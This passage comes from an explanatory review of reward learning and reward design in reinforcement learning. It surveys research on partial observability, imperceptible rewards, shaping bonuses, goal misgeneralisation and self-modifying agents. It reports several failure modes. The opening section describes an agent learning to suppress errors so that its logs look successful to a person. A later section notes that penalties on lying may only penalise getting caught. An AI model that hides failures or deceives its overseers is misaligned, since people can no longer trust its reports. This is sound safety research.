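If the learning program is given the person's exact beliefs after each observation, it can search for a return function that explains the person's choices given those beliefs, but sometimes more than one fits. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the person considers both equally likely, their choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, so more comparisons can't distinguish between pairs of values with the same average. Values of 10 for both kinds explain the choices as well as −90 for a success without suppression and 110 for a success with it. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors.

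Other tasks have no such ambiguity. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy. A successful NumPy installation is silent by default, so the person can't tell it from no attempt, but the returns of the other attempts give enough equations to solve for the missing values.

Lang and colleagues tested two versions of each example with a simulated person. The standard method failed in all four cases. The method that accounted for the person's beliefs found the best policy in three. In one of those three, the ambiguity in the CUDA example remained, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. Lang and colleagues also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return.

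In these tiny examples, the researchers specified the person's beliefs. Real people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, and they differ in what they assume. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about, or combining quick judgements of partial logs with more laborious judgements of complete ones. The laborious judgements would play the same role as the laboratory evaluations in the robot example. The person could also question the agent, but would need some way to get truthful answers.

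### When the learning program has to infer the state

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies errors in the learning program's own beliefs. The program has a record of observations and actions, but not of the hidden states. It learns a POMDP from data, uses it to compute a belief state at each step, and fits a reward to people's comparisons of these belief sequences. People's choices follow the beliefs that the correct model would give, so the people in this setting aren't misinformed.

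The error in the learned reward has a bound of the form

c₁ ÷ √N + c₂ε ÷ √ζ + c₃√ζ

where N is the number of comparisons, ε bounds the average error in the beliefs, and ζ is a quantity added to keep the calculation stable. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons divides the first term by about ten but doesn't reduce the other two. With the recommended ζ, which is roughly proportional to ε, those two terms shrink only as √ε. Once N is around 1/ε, leaving out constants and logarithms, a designer can lower the bound more by improving the model than by paying for more comparisons.

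The beliefs also have to recover from errors. Zolnouri and Cayci require

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap from any two starting states, and κ_Φ measures the same overlap for observations. If κ_Φ is close to zero, κ_P has to be above about ¾. A hidden fact that never changes makes κ_P zero, so the hidden-worm world fails this condition too. The constant c₁ also grows exponentially with the length of the sequences. With the settings of their reward experiment, going from 10 steps to 100 would multiply it by about 50 million.

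In that experiment, the learned reward improved with more comparisons and was generally worse when the beliefs were less accurate. The researchers set the belief errors by hand instead of running a learned model, so the test supports only the last stage of the theory. The theory also covers only recorded data, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that acts on the learned reward and reaches situations outside that data.

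### Valuing what the agent cannot perceive

An agent can also care about something without receiving any signal of it. Someone in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa may never see the result. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks when an agent can learn to pursue such a goal.

An agent sometimes can't tell from its observations how much reward it is getting. Suppose there are two hidden states that look the same, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 0. One action always leads to the good state and another always leads to the bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can undo any mistake by switching actions, but it never learns which action is right. If it starts in a state with reward ½ and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its expected return is 5, whereas an agent that knew the right action would get 9.5.

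A designer might try to avoid the problem by giving the agent, at each step, the reward expected under its current beliefs. This preserves every policy's expected return, so it doesn't distort the agent's choices. But in this example the expected reward is always ½, so every policy seems to earn 5 and the agent has no measured regret, even though it misses almost half of what an informed agent would get.

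Kosoy therefore allows rewards to depend only on differences that the agent could in principle detect. An instrumental state describes the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under every possible course of action. If these probabilities are the same in two situations, the situations are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward must also vary continuously, and the reward of a random mixture of states must be the average of their rewards.

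Kosoy proves that every such reward can be measured by an experiment that eventually ends, with its result scored so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Running the experiment may reduce the reward the agent gets. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but that makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look often enough to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

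The agent's average loss per step then goes to zero as γ approaches 1, if the experiments take a bounded time on average and no mistake is permanent. The bound on this loss shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 cuts it by about a factor of ten. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state, but not that it knows what the state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see every gold and silver ball without knowing which metal is heavier. Kosoy left the case of hidden states for later work.

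The algorithm behind the proof repeatedly samples a possible world from the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then runs an experiment to measure the reward. The scheduled experiments matter because optimism alone can fail. If the agent can't observe the reward, nothing corrects an overestimate. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) presents an exploration strategy for partly observable rewards that avoids this problem and provably converges to an optimal policy.

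An agent can't run experiments after its own destruction. For example, a bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet to save someone, and the value of doing so depends on events it will never observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proposes adding an adviser who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable and what their results are worth. Kosoy considers it plausible that such an agent could learn to act well, but hasn't proved it.

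## Does the reward still work when the agent or its world changes?

Kosoy's agent loses less per step as it looks further ahead. An agent whose reward is tuned to its limits can instead lose more as it looks further ahead, because the reward may work only while the agent has those limits.

### A bonus that stops working

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a door three squares down a corridor. At each step it can move forward, move back or wait. The designer gives it a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel, which ends the task. If the robot plans only one step ahead, it sees no reward from its starting square and wanders at random. So the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step that ends two squares from the door and 0.2 for each step that ends one square from it. The robot now walks straight to the door.

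Suppose the designer installs a faster computer in the robot, so it can plan two steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99. On the last square before the door, delivering at once is worth 1. Waiting one step and then delivering is worth 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.19, so the robot waits. It makes the same plan on every later step and never delivers. A robot that plans without limit also waits, because waiting forever at 0.2 per step is worth 20.

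| Planning depth | Designer's reward | With the bonus | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wanders, then delivers | Delivers at once | Delivers at once |
| 2 | Wanders, then delivers | Never delivers | Delivers at once |
| 3 or more | Delivers at once | Never delivers | Delivers at once |

The last column uses the same values, 0.1 and 0.2, as a potential that is 0 at the start and at the door. On the last square, delivering is now worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and waiting first is worth slightly less.

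The designer's reward was good enough for the better robot, so the bonus only did harm after the upgrade. The penalty on fish in Fish-or-Bait would also hold back a faster learner.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, looked for such failures in learning agents. They call a reward overfitted if it performs better than another reward with one learning set-up but worse across a wider range of set-ups.

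Their test used a version of Singh and colleagues' world in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. Food and water are in two corners of a small grid, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents for each reward in each setting. Each agent trained for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps.

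One reward gave 0.1 to an agent that was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new runs, agents averaged about 94,000 fed steps over their training with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99. The reward favours eating at both discount factors, so the delivery robot's problem doesn't explain the gap. Slow learning is a more likely cause. When an agent's value table starts at zero, a reward of −1 in almost every state makes those starting values very optimistic, and the optimism takes about 20 times longer to wear off at 0.99 than at 0.8.

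Booth and colleagues also ranked all the rewards in each setting and compared the rankings, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate gave values from 0.04 to 0.12. Comparisons among four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards, gave values from −0.08 to 0.25. Each score averages only ten runs, so noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement. One reward scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

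Experienced designers made similar mistakes. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every algorithm could learn from the designer's reward, yet 29 participants changed it. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. One such reward gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and its best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had rated how good each state seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The delivery bonus has the same error.

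Booth and colleagues advise designers to define two reward functions, one that states the problem and one that serves as a setting of the learning algorithm. A designer who changes the algorithm would then keep the first and search again only for the second.

### Learning which reward to use

Searching for a new reward after every change takes a lot of computation. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) describes an agent that learns from earlier tasks which reward to start with in the next one.

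Their first test uses a three-by-three maze with food and a shelter. The shelter breaks with probability 0.1 per step and stays broken until the agent returns to it. Each task has its own designer's reward, with a bonus for eating and a penalty for every step the shelter is broken. The agent knows the size of both and the rules of the maze, but it plans only two steps ahead. Its own reward adds a weighted recency bonus for squares it has not visited lately, and a negative weight keeps it near home.

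Guo and colleagues compared four agents. One used the designer's reward alone. A second started each task with the designer's reward and tuned the recency weight with PGRD, the gradient method described earlier. A third carried its tuned weight over from the previous task. The fourth predicted a starting weight by averaging its final weights from earlier tasks, counting similar tasks more heavily, and then tuned it with PGRD.

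The predicting agent did best and the conventional agent worst at all three average task lengths (50, 200 and 500 steps). Carrying the weight over worked better than starting afresh in the shortest tasks but worse in the longest, where PGRD had time to find a good weight by itself. Prediction takes extra computation, but at every tested amount of time per decision, the best agent was still one that predicted its reward.

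The agent's predictions were rough. As eating becomes more important relative to the shelter, the best weight jumps from about −0.6 or lower to at least 0.3, and averaging blurs this jump. For example, with an eating bonus of 0.5 and a shelter cost of 0.8, the best weight was −0.94, but after 50 tasks the agent predicted a weight of −0.03.

In a second test, routers had to pass packets through a network. Tasks differed in the designer's reward, in where packets were going, or in both. Predicting the reward again did best, including against a method that reused whole policies. Guo and colleagues argue that rewards transfer well because they specify what to do and not how to do it. This test supports that explanation only weakly, because the tuned part of the reward scored each choice of neighbour for each packet destination, which comes close to specifying how to route the packet.

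The agents' planning limits stayed fixed in these tests. A designer could make planning depth another input to the prediction, so that the reward changes when the agent improves, but Guo and colleagues did not try this. Some rewards work without changes in a new world. The model-error penalty, for example, carried over from the Dark Room to Windy. In other cases, no single Markov reward can express the task in both worlds.

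### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new world even when its reward is correct there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies one such failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 per maze on average. Training with limited computation may stop at this policy because it is so close to optimal. If the cheese is mostly elsewhere after training, the same mouse will usually fail.

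Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead of average return. The regret in a maze is the best possible return minus the return the mouse gets. An adversary looks for mazes with high regret, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse can see the whole maze and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of optimal for any mix of the mazes. For this method to work, the adversary must be able to produce the rare mazes, and the reward must be correct in them. *GIFT* (2026) warns that rewards learned from people can give misleading values in unfamiliar states, so they may not meet the second condition.

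In the experiments with cheese in the corner, ordinary training on random mazes worked only if the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods worked with 1%. In a harder task with keys and chests, however, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return from the mouse's best return so far, and the mouse rarely did well by chance in the informative mazes. With the exact best returns, the same method worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 was informative.

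The guarantee weakens under partial observability. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. No mouse can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5, because it has to guess. A mouse that needlessly loses 0.5 in ordinary mazes then has the same worst-case regret as one that loses nothing there, and training has no reason to prefer the better mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the shortfall after training is at most

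ε + g

where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that no policy could avoid in the new world. Here g is 0.5. They suggest refining the rule so that training goes on to reduce regret in the other mazes once it can do no better in the worst ones.

Changing the reward later may not undo what an agent has learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then trained copies to find a different one. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, they still valued features of the first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new goal's other feature much less. So if a designer trains an agent with a bonus and later removes it, some of the bonus's effects may remain. This applies to learned habits,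 but the delivery robot consults its reward at every step, so it would deliver as soon as the designer removed the bonus.

### Agents that modify themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own program might relax its limits without the designer's involvement. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges its future versions by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak studied agents that are not perfectly rational.

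Consider an agent whose choices cost it at most ε in expected return, as judged at the start. With discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent can therefore switch to a program that will do badly later without exceeding ε. The loss from step t onward can be as large as

ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum return of 1/(1 − γ). Errors in what the agent values or believes behave differently. An agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong values never chooses a change that looks worse by those values, so its loss has a fixed limit.

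Here are the bounds for γ = 0.99, where the maximum return is 100. The error is 0.01 in each row, though it measures a different thing in each:

| Imperfection | At the start | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choices | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Wrong values | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

A fixed limit on the loss can still be large. The worst-case loss from wrong beliefs is at least half the bound, so an agent whose beliefs are off by one percentage point at every step can lose half of all the reward it could have earned from the start. The loss from a discount factor that is too low also has a fixed limit.

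These are worst cases, since Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. The loss also grows only if the agent's choices are good as judged from the start but not in every later situation. If they stay within ε of optimal in every situation the agent meets, the loss never exceeds ε.

A reward tuned to an agent's limits deliberately gives it wrong values. Under the theorem, a perfect optimiser has no reason to correct them, so an agent that improved its own planner could keep a bonus that only its old planner needed. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another risk of self-modification, in which changes that raise performance now leave the agent less able to learn from later corrections.

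### Should the agent's reward stay close to the designer's?

One way to avoid these problems is to give the agent the designer's reward and improve the agent instead. Google DeepMind (2020) says that the algorithm should make the agent good at getting reward, and the reward should capture the intended outcome. Booth and colleagues' results offer some support, since the designer's reward was the best of the 107 for both A2C and PPO, the only pair of algorithms that shared a best reward.

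Even Sutton and Barto's textbook departs from its rule that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how. Booth and colleagues point out that the book's Dyna-Q+ agent adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward, where κ is a constant and τ is the time since the agent last tried an action. This bonus closely resembles the recency bonus. An agent that can't learn or plan well enough with the designer's reward will perform poorly if given only that reward.

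A more basic difficulty is that staying close to the designer's reward assumes someone can write it down. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows which reward would lead a very capable agent to care about people's welfare, and that the wrong one would make it indifferent to whether they live or die. For example, a penalty for lying in practice penalizes getting caught.

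Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about maximising it. Byrnes adds that neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns from rewards much more than they study what it finds rewarding. The field Byrnes proposes would study how human drives at least sometimes produce compassion and respect for norms, and would look for new kinds of reward for machines.

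One argument for taking such agents seriously is that people learn to drive with little instruction, while self-driving cars took years of work and billions of dollars. Readers objected that people already have years of experience when they start learning, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. Byrnes replied that reward functions were not meant to explain the difference. One of these readers then doubted that any single number is safe to maximise hard in an open-ended world, and saw reward as one part of a design that also includes training data, constraints and ways to inspect the agent. This objection is harder to answer, because Byrnes has no reward function that would refute it and accepts that none may exist.

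Byrnes also asks for something the optimal reward problem doesn't provide. A search that scores rewards by how well the current agent performs can select a reward, like the delivery robot's bonus, that works only because the agent is weak.
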